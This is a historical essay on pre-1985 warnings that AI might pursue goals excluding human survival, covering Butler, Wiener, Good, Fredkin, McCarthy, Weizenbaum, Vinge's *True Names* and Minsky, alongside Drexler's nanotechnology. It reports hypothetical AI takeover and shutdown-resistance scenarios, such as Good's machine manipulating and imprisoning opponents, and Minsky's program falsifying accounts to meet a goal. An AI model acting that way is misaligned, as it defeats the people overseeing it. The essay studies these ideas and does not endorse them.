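# Early warnings that artificial intelligence might have goals that leave out human survival, and how the 1980s framed them

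## What the worry claims, and what AI and nanotechnology meant in the 1980s

In the 1980s a few computer scientists and futurists argued that a genuinely intelligent machine might pursue its own goals, and that these might not include human survival. They made the case in scattered essays, lectures and popular books, when most commercial artificial intelligence did narrow technical jobs for large companies. The best known of the books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, discussed the danger from thinking machines alongside the danger from molecular machines able to copy themselves. Similar fears date back to the nineteenth century, and they continue today in the research field of alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

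### Four claims in one

Put plainly, the worry is that people will build machines cleverer than themselves, that the machines will turn out to be pursuing something nobody asked for, that people will be in the way, and that by then nobody will be able to switch the machines off. Four claims sit inside that sentence:

- Machines will surpass us.
- They will have goals we did not choose.
- Those goals will conflict with our survival.
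- We will be unable to stop them.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Chess programs surpassed the best human players decades ago, but they still pursue only the win that their programmers specified. Even a weak machine can develop a goal that nobody chose: a cleaning robot that scores points for collecting dirt might learn to empty its bag and start again, though its owner would unplug it. A highly intelligent machine might care only about prime numbers and leave people alone. Whether people can stop something has little to do with its intelligence, as Australia's failure to get rid of the cane toad shows.

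The full worry requires all four claims to be true. If the four were unrelated and each had even odds, the chance of all being true would be one in sixteen. But they are related. A machine that plans better than people do is harder to stop, so anyone who grants that machines will surpass us should also raise the odds that we will be unable to stop them. Much of the disagreement is over how far to raise those odds. The writers discussed below differ in which of the four claims they make, and in which they argue for rather than assume.

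### Final goals, subgoals and indifference

A machine has a goal, in the sense relevant here, if it chooses its actions by whether they bring about some outcome, even if it has no feelings.

Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister in another city. She needs a train ticket, and cash to buy it. The visit is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. The ticket and the cash are subgoals, which she pursues only as means. If a friend offers her a lift, she will stop wanting the ticket but still want to visit her sister, which shows that the ticket was only a subgoal.

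A programmer who gives a machine a final goal does not usually specify the subgoals. A capable planner works them out itself and may arrive at some that nobody foresaw. A subgoal can be harmful even when the final goal is not. For example, a person late for a train may shove others on the platform without wishing them harm.

This is why the worry does not depend on machines that hate people. A machine whose goals do not mention people would harm them only if they stood in its way or used something it needed, whereas a machine that hated people would have their suffering or death as a final goal and would go out of its way to reach them. Engineers who build a reservoir similarly flood the burrows on the valley floor and drown the animals, even though their plans do not mention them.

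Whether a machine hates people or is merely indifferent to them affects how likely the danger is and what anyone could do about it. A machine would hate people only if somebody put the hatred there or some process produced it, but it could be indifferent just because its designers specified a task and forgot the rest. Leaving hatred out would be enough to prevent a hateful machine. To prevent an indifferent one, somebody has to put in a regard for people, which means working out what such a regard consists of.

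### Why extinction was already a familiar subject

Readers in the early 1980s already knew that a technology might end the human race. The United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell asked whether a full-scale nuclear war might leave no survivors. In December 1983 a group of scientists that included Carl Sagan published calculations on what they called nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens and chills the planet for months. The danger came from what governments might do, by decision or by mistake, because a warhead has no goals of its own. The writers on AI were asking people to imagine a much less familiar danger of similar scale, in which the machine acted partly on its own initiative.

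### Artificial intelligence around 1985

The AI that companies bought in these years was the expert system, a program that applies a large stock of if-then rules, usually collected by interviewing specialists, to one case after another. R1, the first commercial success, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, using rules roughly like this: if the order includes another disk drive and the cabinet has no free slot, add a second cabinet. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a standard textbook's estimate that R1 was saving Digital $40 million a year by 1986. According to the textbook, the whole industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

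In 1981 Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and a stern critic of his own field, explained the plan in The New York Review of Books in 1983. The Japanese wanted to combine a programming language suited to logical inference with machines that carry out many steps at once, so that the computers could draw conclusions very quickly from masses of stored knowledge. Weizenbaum expected some remarkable hardware, but he thought full success was very unlikely if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. The United States nonetheless set up a research consortium in response to the Japanese project, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

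Much of the American money came from the military. Weizenbaum put the computer research spending of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at around $500 million. *The Fifth Generation*, the book he was reviewing, by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, held out the hope of weapons that would make the "smart" arms of 1982 look like "extremely complex wind-up toys". This alarmed Weizenbaum, but for different reasons from Drexler's. He feared that people would choose to use the machines to kill more efficiently, and that they would hand over decisions about their own values in exchange for convenience. His warning would hold even if no machine ever acquired a goal of its own.

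Hardly anyone in the field was promising a machine with human breadth. Researchers had made such promises in the 1950s and 1960s and remembered that they had failed. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, guessed that the remaining work would take "five to 500 years" and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too far ahead of results. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated hardware growth towards an estimate of the brain's computing power, and they drew little on expert systems. Muehlhauser admits that the evidence is mixed but concludes that the excitement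 of the early 1980s was about useful narrow programs.

The futurists had a different kind of AI in mind. According to chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, a "genuine, flexible AI system must evolve ideas". On this understanding, genuine AI can form, test and revise ideas across many subjects. R1 did none of this. It could not discover that one of its rules was mistaken, and it dealt only with computer orders. (Drexler did take encouragement from EURISKO, an experimental program that revised its own rules.) So neither the success of expert systems nor their harmlessness was good evidence about whether the worry was justified. Arguments about genuine AI in 1985 had to rest on general principles because there was no example to examine.

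### Molecular nanotechnology, assemblers and replicators

Drexler's other subject, molecular nanotechnology, was also a proposal without a working example. The term means building objects by positioning molecules under programmed control. Ordinary manufacturers, even of microchips, handle atoms in bulk and accept the resulting irregularities.

The idea goes back to a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959, which the institute's magazine published the following February as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Workers in atomic plants already handled radioactive material with mechanical hands that copied a distant operator's movements. Feynman proposed building such hands at a quarter of normal size, using them to make quarter-size tools and another set of hands a quarter the size of the first, and so on. He also wanted each set of hands to make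 ten of the next. Six rounds of this would shrink the tools about four thousand times and multiply them to a million. A billion lathes on that scale would use less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman saw nothing in the principles of physics against "maneuvering things atom by atom", and said nobody had done it because we are too big.

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, proposed building upward from molecules. He pointed out that living cells are full of machinery of the right size. Bacteria drive their tails with a rotary motor. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, much as a factory tool follows a punched tape. Engineers could begin by designing new proteins and assembling them into machines that hold reactive molecules in place, so that bonds form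 only where the designer wants them. Those machines could then build a second generation from tougher materials that could work in conditions that would destroy a protein.

Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which raised doubts about whether anyone could design one. Drexler answered that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably, whereas scientists have to explain them all. With twenty kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 can have about 10<sup>1300</sup> different sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, that would still leave 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. He also rejected the argument that evolution would already have produced such machines if they were useful, since the same reasoning would imply that the wheel is useless. Evolution moves in small steps and cannot reach everything that physics permits.

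The folding argument has held up well. By 1988 Drexler could point to a protein that chemists had designed from scratch, even though the general prediction problem remained unsolved. He acknowledged that the later stages rest on analogy. He offered no detailed designs and warned twice that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required. He also wrote that automated molecular production could cut labor costs to nearly zero, including for making more production equipment, and that people concerned with humanity's long-range future would have to consider the technology's "opportunities and dangers."

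This path ends with a machine that *Engines of Creation* calls an assembler. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of the book, describes a device that adds a few atoms at a time to an object, in nearly any stable arrangement. He says it could make almost anything people can design, "including more assemblers". But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that Drexler expressly denied that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

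A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium or a machine. An assembler becomes one when it has the instructions, materials and energy to build another assembler that can do the same. Feynman's hands also multiplied, but only under an operator and only until they reached the smallest scale. Replicators can keep doubling for as long as their supplies last. This makes them attractive to manufacturers, but it is also the basis for gray goo, an imagined accident in which uncontrolled replicators destroy the living world. Drexler later dropped replicators from his plans. In a letter written for the 2006 edition, he called tiny self-replicating machines unnecessary and preferred desktop-size factories, which the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986, compares to a microwave oven.

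No general-purpose assembler existed in the 1980s, and none exists as of December 2026. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal, although researchers can now fold DNA into programmed shapes and use AI to help design proteins. In 1996 the Foresight Institute offered $250,000 for both a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device, and nobody had claimed the prize twenty years later. Chemists have also used the word "assembler" for more limited devices. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, for example, describes one that makes only polymers.

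The closest approach so far came in 2026 from Megan Cowie and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies. Sceptics had long doubted that any tool could pick up an atom and then release it in the right place. Future Timeline (2026) explains that Cowie's group avoided this problem by using a molecular tool that carries two carbon atoms as part of its own structure. The pair bonds to a prepared site on a silicon surface, and the tool's link to the carbon breaks as it pulls away. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an account friendly to the program, acknowledges that such experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler". The experiments give chemists a few more reliable operations. An assembler would need far more of them, performed automatically in long sequences, and a replicating assembler would also have to build all of its own parts.

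## Warnings before 1980: machine successors and machines with independent goals

Before 1980, people who worried about machines gave two kinds of warning. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines could improve generation by generation until they ran the world, even if nobody gave them a bad instruction. The other warning was that a machine might faithfully carry out a wrong instruction, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the best early version of it in 1960. The statistician I. J. Good drew on both warnings between 1959 and 1970 and added a reason to expect the change to be sudden.

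### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler, later a well-known novelist, was raising sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts how he responded to it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in 1862, then a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863.

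Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. In his account, pocket watches descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. Human convenience takes the place of natural selection, because people keep building the machines that serve them best and drop the rest. This process doesn't require machines to have goals. Each improvement suits some owner, but Butler expected the improvements to produce a race of successors, to whom people would be what horses and dogs are to us.

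Butler thought the machines that succeeded us would treat people kindly rather than kill them, and that most of us would be better off domesticated. He reasoned that machines need people to feed, mend and above all build them, so our extinction would harm them much as the death of all its livestock would harm an isolated Britain. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help. That seemed remote to him in 1863, though he joked that people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". A replicator of the kind Drexler later described would end machines' dependence on people.

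Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. Anyone who called this impossible, he said, proved that our servitude had already begun. The tone is satirical and it is hard to tell how much he meant, though his novel *Erewhon* (1872) imagines a country that had taken roughly this advice. Butler made two of the four claims, that machines will surpass us and that we will be unable to stop them. He said almost nothing about their goals. He denied that our survival was at stake because humans and machines depended on each other, which is a real argument, but one he said would hold only for a time.

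Alan Turing took Butler's ending seriously in 1951. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually to take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI catastrophe. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from that year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not discuss what the machines might be trying to achieve.

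### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he credited Butler with predicting that machines might take over. He then argued against the usual reply, that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so people must remain in charge.

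Wiener's counterexample was IBM's checkers program. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer. The programmer had supplied every factor it considered, but he could not foresee its tactics or even the weights it would settle on.

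Wiener granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long it would take them. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch is no use to an operator who finds out too late that he should have pressed it.

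A machine's speed makes it important to get the instruction right at the start, and Wiener thought people were bad at this. He illustrated the problem with stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

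Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. So when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

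Wiener also compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but cannot fully have both. Wiener supposed that many a clever Greek slave must have run the life of his duller Roman master. This example fits poorly with the bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner told it to do. A better instruction would have saved the bottle manufacturer, but it would not have stopped the slave from controlling his master.

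Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied for IBM. In a passage quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he said that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in. This is a fair answer to the slave comparison, at least for the programs of 1960, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine pursued exactly the purpose it was given. Wiener had already made this point in a 1949 essay, which The New York Times commissioned but never ran, predicting that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask.

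Wiener's warning assumed less capable machines than Butler's did. He expected the human brain to remain better at higher-level reasoning for a long time, but he thought machines were dangerous anyway because they were faster and better at particular tasks. In his account, machines end up with goals that people did not choose because people specify the goals carelessly. His war game example shows how such a goal can conflict with human survival, and people react too slowly to intervene. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he warned against rushing, but he did not explain how to check a machine's purpose before starting it.

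### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during World War II. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and the anatomy of the cortex. The argument that made him famous takes up two paragraphs at the end.

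I. J. Good wrote that people could use a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Whether this led to Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

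Good also expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was close to some "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase in lectures of 1949, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He argued that automata below the critical size can build only simpler automata, while each one above it can build something more complex than itself. Good concluded that researchers should work hard on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between roughly 1972 and 1989.

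Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might build increasingly intelligent machines. He thought the main difficulty was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add little to the cost. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He treated the possibility that a machine might put its own continuation ahead of its makers' request as an obstacle to progress, and did not ask what else a selfish machine might do.

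The fullest version came in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

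The third step needs some further support, because a machine that designs better than people is not necessarily able to improve on its own design. But if people managed to design this machine, a better designer should be able to go at least somewhat further. In *The Singularity*, a later philosophical study, Chalmers credits this paper with the basic argument.

Good's argument does not establish how fast or how far machines would improve. If the first redesign took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns would fit into four years. But if the first redesign added ten points of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twenty points. Good's conclusion depended on the gains not shrinking this quickly, and he had no evidence about whether they would. In 1962 he had considered whether machine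 intelligence might have an upper limit, and thought it unlikely.

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often leave out this condition, as in the collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth. The condition is odd because people would build the machine before they knew how to control it, then ask the machine how. They would therefore need to have already made it docile by some other means. A machine that was not docile could answer falsely, and its makers would have trouble noticing. In 1982, Good still suggested building the machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics.

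The blog flyingpenguin, in *Good 1964*, objects to the word "docile" for another reason. The word recalls how men once talked about educating women, and how colonists talked about the people they ruled. Like Wiener's talk of slaves, that might bear on how we should treat such a machine, but it does not make a machine that isn't docile any safer. Good also didn't think people could simply decline to build it. He opened the paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

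Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Novelists and playwrights had been making it for decades. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), manufactured workers called robots grow in power and kill everyone but one man. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) is closer to Wiener's warning: its machines have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. Marvin Minsky of MIT drew on stories of this kind in the 1980s. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991) summarizes the plot of D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), in which a computer built to manage American nuclear weapons links up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to take control of the planet. In 1962 Good had imagined American and Russian machines meeting by satellite and deciding to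 merge, and had welcomed this as a possible route to world government.

### Why the off switch might fail

By 1970 Good was more worried. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) responded with a story to the suggestion that people could simply cut the machine's power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces the story. The machine recommends older men who have no fear of losing their jobs as its operators, and recommends that they be well paid. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as we do with politicians.

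At the start of this story, the machine can only give advice. Its operators follow the advice because it is good, and each recommendation looks reasonable when they accept it. The story shows how a clever machine could make itself hard to switch off. Good assumed the machine would have that goal but did not explain why, and later work took up the question.

Rivalry between nations gives people a motive to leave such a machine running. C. Maxwell Cade, a British writer whom the same timeline quotes, argued in 1966 that a government would lose much of the benefit of a superhuman machine if it restricted the machine's information, but would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment if it didn't. He thought countries that did not hold back would dominate those that did. He expected this to end in a single world dictatorship, with people still alive under it.

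Good considered the possibility that people would become redundant and die out. He wrote that a society of machines might then carry on in complex and interesting ways, but that if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He valued that world at zero and ranked it above societies in which most people live in misery, whose value he took to be negative. This would be extinction through displacement, in which more capable machines replace people without having to kill them. Across his papers, Good argued that machines will surpass us and that we may fail to stop them. He treated their goals as a problem for their designers to solve, and left open whether those goals would conflict with our survival.

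Good wanted an association to study the dangers, and hoped that "by 1980" people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. That discussion did not happen. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has only two entries between 1970 and 1982: an essay by Julius Lukasiewicz, which repeats Good's hope and fear and adds that humans can hardly predict the outcome, and a novel. The list is incomplete and includes only ideas that its compiler thought new. But Edward Fredkin, who gave the most detailed warning of the decade, complained that nobody in the field wanted to talk about it, which also suggests that there was little discussion.

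### Fredkin's warning and his colleagues' annoyance

Pamela McCorduck interviewed Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, for *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI. He told her that there would eventually be AIs with "independent goals" no matter what anyone did. He thought there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he did not know of one. His reason, which was close to Wiener's point about slaves, was that it is very hard to keep something a million times smarter than you as a slave.

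Fredkin also did not expect much conversation with such machines. He imagined two of them, Sam and George, exchanging data. Someone knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the question is finished, Sam has said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said in their lives. Taken literally, this is absurd, since it would mean something like 10<sup>19</sup> words in a couple of seconds, far beyond any data link yet built. But even a machine only a thousand times faster than us would find us slow company. In a later memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled Fredkin's view that mature AIs would find humans dull and might keep us as pets. This is close to Butler's comparison of humans to horses and dogs, except that Fredkin's machines would not need their animals.

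He rejected pulling the plug as a safeguard. A machine that intelligent, he argued, could make sure people left it on, whatever its real motives, perhaps by giving them "a few tidbits" such as the cure for some disease. This supplied part of what Good had left out, that a machine's owners might not want to switch it off even if it was neither hostile nor selfish.

Fredkin saw no way to stop the work either. For five dollars he could buy a better machine than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. He expected that a paper boy would soon be able to save up for enough computing power, and that a lone genius might then build an AI in private. He thought governments could not license computers, and the only measure he thought might work was to make any use of electricity a capital crime everywhere at once. The Russians were also working on AI. If a mad scientist were building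 one in the mountains of Ecuador, Fredkin thought, only another AI would be able to find him.

He expected events to move fast once they began. AIs might do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years, and if this happened at Stanford, the Stanford AI Lab might suddenly hold immense power. This is hard to reconcile with his first point. If AIs will have independent goals whatever we do, it is unclear whether the lab would hold that power for long, or whether it matters much who builds the first one. Perhaps he thought the builders would keep control for a while, and that what they did in that time would matter.

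Fredkin said his colleagues got annoyed when he raised all this. By his account, some admitted that he was right but thought it a great disservice to tell the world. Others advised him to wait until AI was more obviously on the way, which he thought would be too late. But McCorduck writes in the same chapter that Minsky told her a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe.

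Fredkin asserted three of the four claims outright: that machines will surpass us, that they will have goals of their own, and that we will be unable to stop them. He was less definite about human survival. He thought humanity would probably destroy itself through war or disease unless many people worked to avoid it. He wanted researchers to bring AI about in whatever way was best for society, but he offered no design for a safer machine.

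### McCarthy's answer

In September 1976 John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford lab, drafted comments on a survey of AI by Minsky that recounted some science-fiction scenarios. McCarthy wrote that science-fiction writers need a conflict between roughly equal opponents in which one person's effort decides the outcome, and that this distorts their idea of what AI would be like.

McCarthy then argued that machines would not have motives like ours unless people went to a lot of trouble to provide them. Humans do not usually have one goal that governs all the others. Our goals often begin as a means to food or approval, then become independent and may even work against the goals they came from. Tiredness changes what we want from the next five years. This motivational structure evolved for a way of life that even tribal societies no longer lead, and McCarthy thought it would be "both difficult and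 inappropriate" to reproduce it in a program. It seemed attainable to make a machine obedient and to require it to fully inform its user of the consequences of every course of action it was considering.

This is a good answer to *R.U.R.*, and a better answer to Wiener than Samuel's. McCarthy's factory program would have to tell its owner about the warehouse full of unsold bottles before making any more. But even a simple plan has endless consequences, so the program would have to select the ones that matter to the owner, which requires knowing a good deal about what the owner wants. The owner also needs time to read the report, and Wiener's machines act too fast to allow it.

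McCarthy's other safeguard was to separate programs that give advice from programs with power to act. He held that nobody should give operational powers to a program they do not understand in an area where its actions could be disastrous, and that people should distinguish between taking ideas from a program's advice and trusting it. Good's story of the operators shows the difficulty, because his machine starts with advice alone and wins because people come to trust it. McCarthy's rule would protect careful users for as long as they stayed careful. Fredkin objected that someone else would not be careful. He told McCorduck that McCarthy's idea of asking an AI what to do assumed that the good guys would have it first.

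McCarthy was specifically disputing the claim that machines will have goals we did not choose. He still expected AI to bring dangers and problems, but different ones from those in the stories. He thought that people would learn more about controlling intelligent machines as they learned more about intelligence.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that there are tasks people should not give to computers, even if computers can perform them. He objected above all to replacing people in roles that depend on respect, understanding and love. McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question itself was a mistake because computers should not judge people.

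He had seen how readily people would let machines into such roles. His program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back into questions, and he was dismayed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy. At Stanford in 1965, McCorduck watched the visiting Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov use a similar program. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but he began to tell it his worries about his wife and children.

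Weizenbaum's argument, like his 1983 warning about military computing, depends on none of the four claims, because it could be wrong to make a program a judge even if it stops when told. McCarthy's obedient machine would not satisfy him, since his objection was never that machines disobey. Fredkin answered that Weizenbaum wanted to stop time, and that this was impossible. Fredkin may be right about the field as a whole, where if one researcher refuses the work, it is left to someone else. But Weizenbaum was also addressing individual researchers, who can still refuse.

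## 1981 to 1984: Minsky, Vinge and Good on machines that put their own goals first

Joseph Weizenbaum wanted people to keep some decisions for themselves, but Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) imagines a United States where they have kept very few. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, finished it in January 1980. Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword for a new edition in 1984, in which he briefly explained how a machine might come to put its own goals ahead of its makers'. Between the novella's publication and Minsky's afterword, Good published a paper on ethical machines, and Vinge wrote a short magazine essay on intelligence greater than ours.

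### The Mailman

Vinge traced *True Names* to an encounter around 1979, which he described to Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview from the 1990s. He was connected to his university's computer from home when a stranger began typing to him, and each tried to find out who the other was. Eventually Vinge said he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, and hung up. The plot of *True Names* depends on people making the opposite mistake and taking a program for a person.

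Its hero, Roger Pollack, writes interactive novels and breaks into computers for fun as Mr. Slippery. He belongs to the Coven, a club of hackers who meet in a simulated castle and hide their legal names from one another, because anyone who learns a hacker's name can blackmail him. Federal agents have learned Pollack's name and force him to help identify another member, the Mailman, whom they suspect of tampering with government records and the programs that make government decisions.

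The Mailman communicates only through an old teleprinter in the castle hall and takes between an hour and a week to reply. It recruits hackers by promising them countries to rule, and it seems to have arranged a coup in Venezuela. Erythrina, one of the ablest members of the Coven, believes it kills its recruits once it has learned their names. She thinks its replies are slow because it is at least half an hour away by radio, probably in the asteroid belt, so she suspects it is an alien.

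Pollack and Erythrina use the government's passwords to hunt for the Mailman, seizing more computers as they go. Their opponent is a simulation of a dead hacker, which the Mailman uses as a guard. At the height of the fight, Pollack, Erythrina and the simulation hold nearly all the connected computing power on Earth. The simulation remarks that they could exterminate the human race, and sets off three warheads in their silos in Utah to emphasize the point. Pollack and Erythrina defeat it and wipe hundreds of trillions of bytes of program they cannot understand. They then give up their power, because Erythrina has calculated that keeping it would mean destroying at least four major cities.

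That summer Pollack begins to fear that Erythrina has taken the Mailman's place. He travels to Providence with a gun and finds a frail old woman named Debby Charteris, who tells him what the Mailman was. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small program, a kernel, that would live inside a large system and slowly grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes the system's operators made. The program was slow and expensive, and the managers saw either the parallel with Frankenstein or a threat to their own positions, so they cancelled the project. Erythrina guesses that somebody left a copy behind. The Mailman's replies were slow because it needed hours of computing to sustain a few seconds of self-awareness, and it had been self-aware for fifteen or twenty hours in total.

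### Where its purpose came from

Erythrina says that the Mailman was "only doing what he had been designed to do". It was taking over the network to protect it from everybody, including its owners. So its final goal, protection, came from the NSA. The Mailman worked out only the subgoals for itself, such as getting rid of talented hackers. An owner can damage a computer system as badly as an intruder can, and a guard built to keep working despite its operators' mistakes has no reason to exempt those operators.

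Minsky describes the Mailman differently, saying in the 1984 printing that it has "motives of its very own". Perhaps he only meant that its owners no longer shared its motives. But if he meant that it had acquired new ones, little in the story supports him. A federal agent does say that the Mailman wants control and seems to have an ideology, but at that point the agents think the Mailman is a man.

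The account of the NSA project admittedly rests on Erythrina alone. She traced it from the wreckage, admits to a small lie in the same conversation, and has her own use for the kernel. Still, Vinge offers no other solution to the mystery, and he plainly means readers to accept this one. It is also the more troubling of the two readings. Engineers might hope to notice a machine acquiring a strange new motive, but they would find nothing new in one that still has the motive they gave it.

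Vinge's remedy is to put a trustworthy person in the machine's place. Erythrina has adapted the kernel to accept a human personality and is gradually moving herself into it, so that she will survive her body's death. Pollack could probably still stop her, but he lets her continue. He reflects that every race must pass through a few years or decades in which its future depends on the goodwill of one or two persons. He has some evidence of Erythrina's goodwill, since she has already given up the power to rule the world once. Minsky wondered whether the copy would be Erythrina or only a new being that resembled her. If it is a new being, her record is weaker evidence of how it will behave.

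### Minsky's three risks

Most of the afterword is about the human mind. Minsky argued that people control their bodies and thoughts with simple signals while knowing very little about the mechanisms involved. When you turn a corner on foot, for example, you tip yourself so that you start to fall toward the inside of the turn, then catch yourself on the next step, but you are only aware of deciding to turn.

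He expected people to direct computers in the same way. Instead of writing out procedures, they would convey their intentions by words, gestures and examples, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this but saw three risks in it. Suppose the owner of a furniture factory that has lost money three years running tells such a program to end the losses.

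Minsky began with how people deceive themselves when they have trouble giving an instruction. They like to think that they know what they want and just can't express it. He thought this assumed an inner self with "pure and unmixed wishes" that only need to be expressed better. The factory owner wants the losses to end, but she also wants to keep her forty workers, go on making the chairs her father designed, and retire in two years. She has never had to decide how many jobs the chairs are worth, so a program could understand every word she says and still not learn the answer, which she doesn't have yet.

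Later readers have tended to soften this point. LessWrong's summary of early thinking about AI risk attributes Minsky's worry to our difficulty in expressing our true desires. That is close to the comforting idea he was attacking, because if we already had the desires and only failed to express them, patient questioning would fix the problem.

The next risk Minsky described was giving a servant too much freedom in choosing its methods. The more methods it can use, the more can go wrong, and the master may find out too late to turn back. He cited *The Monkey's Paw*, as Wiener had. Suppose the owner decides that nobody will be dismissed, the chairs will stay, and the books must balance by December. A spreadsheet can't do much harm with that instruction, but a program with access to her accounts could stop paying suppliers until January, borrow from the pension fund, or record the year's repairs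 as investments so that the loss disappears on paper. She can forbid the tricks she foresees, but she bought the program to find methods she wouldn't think of herself.

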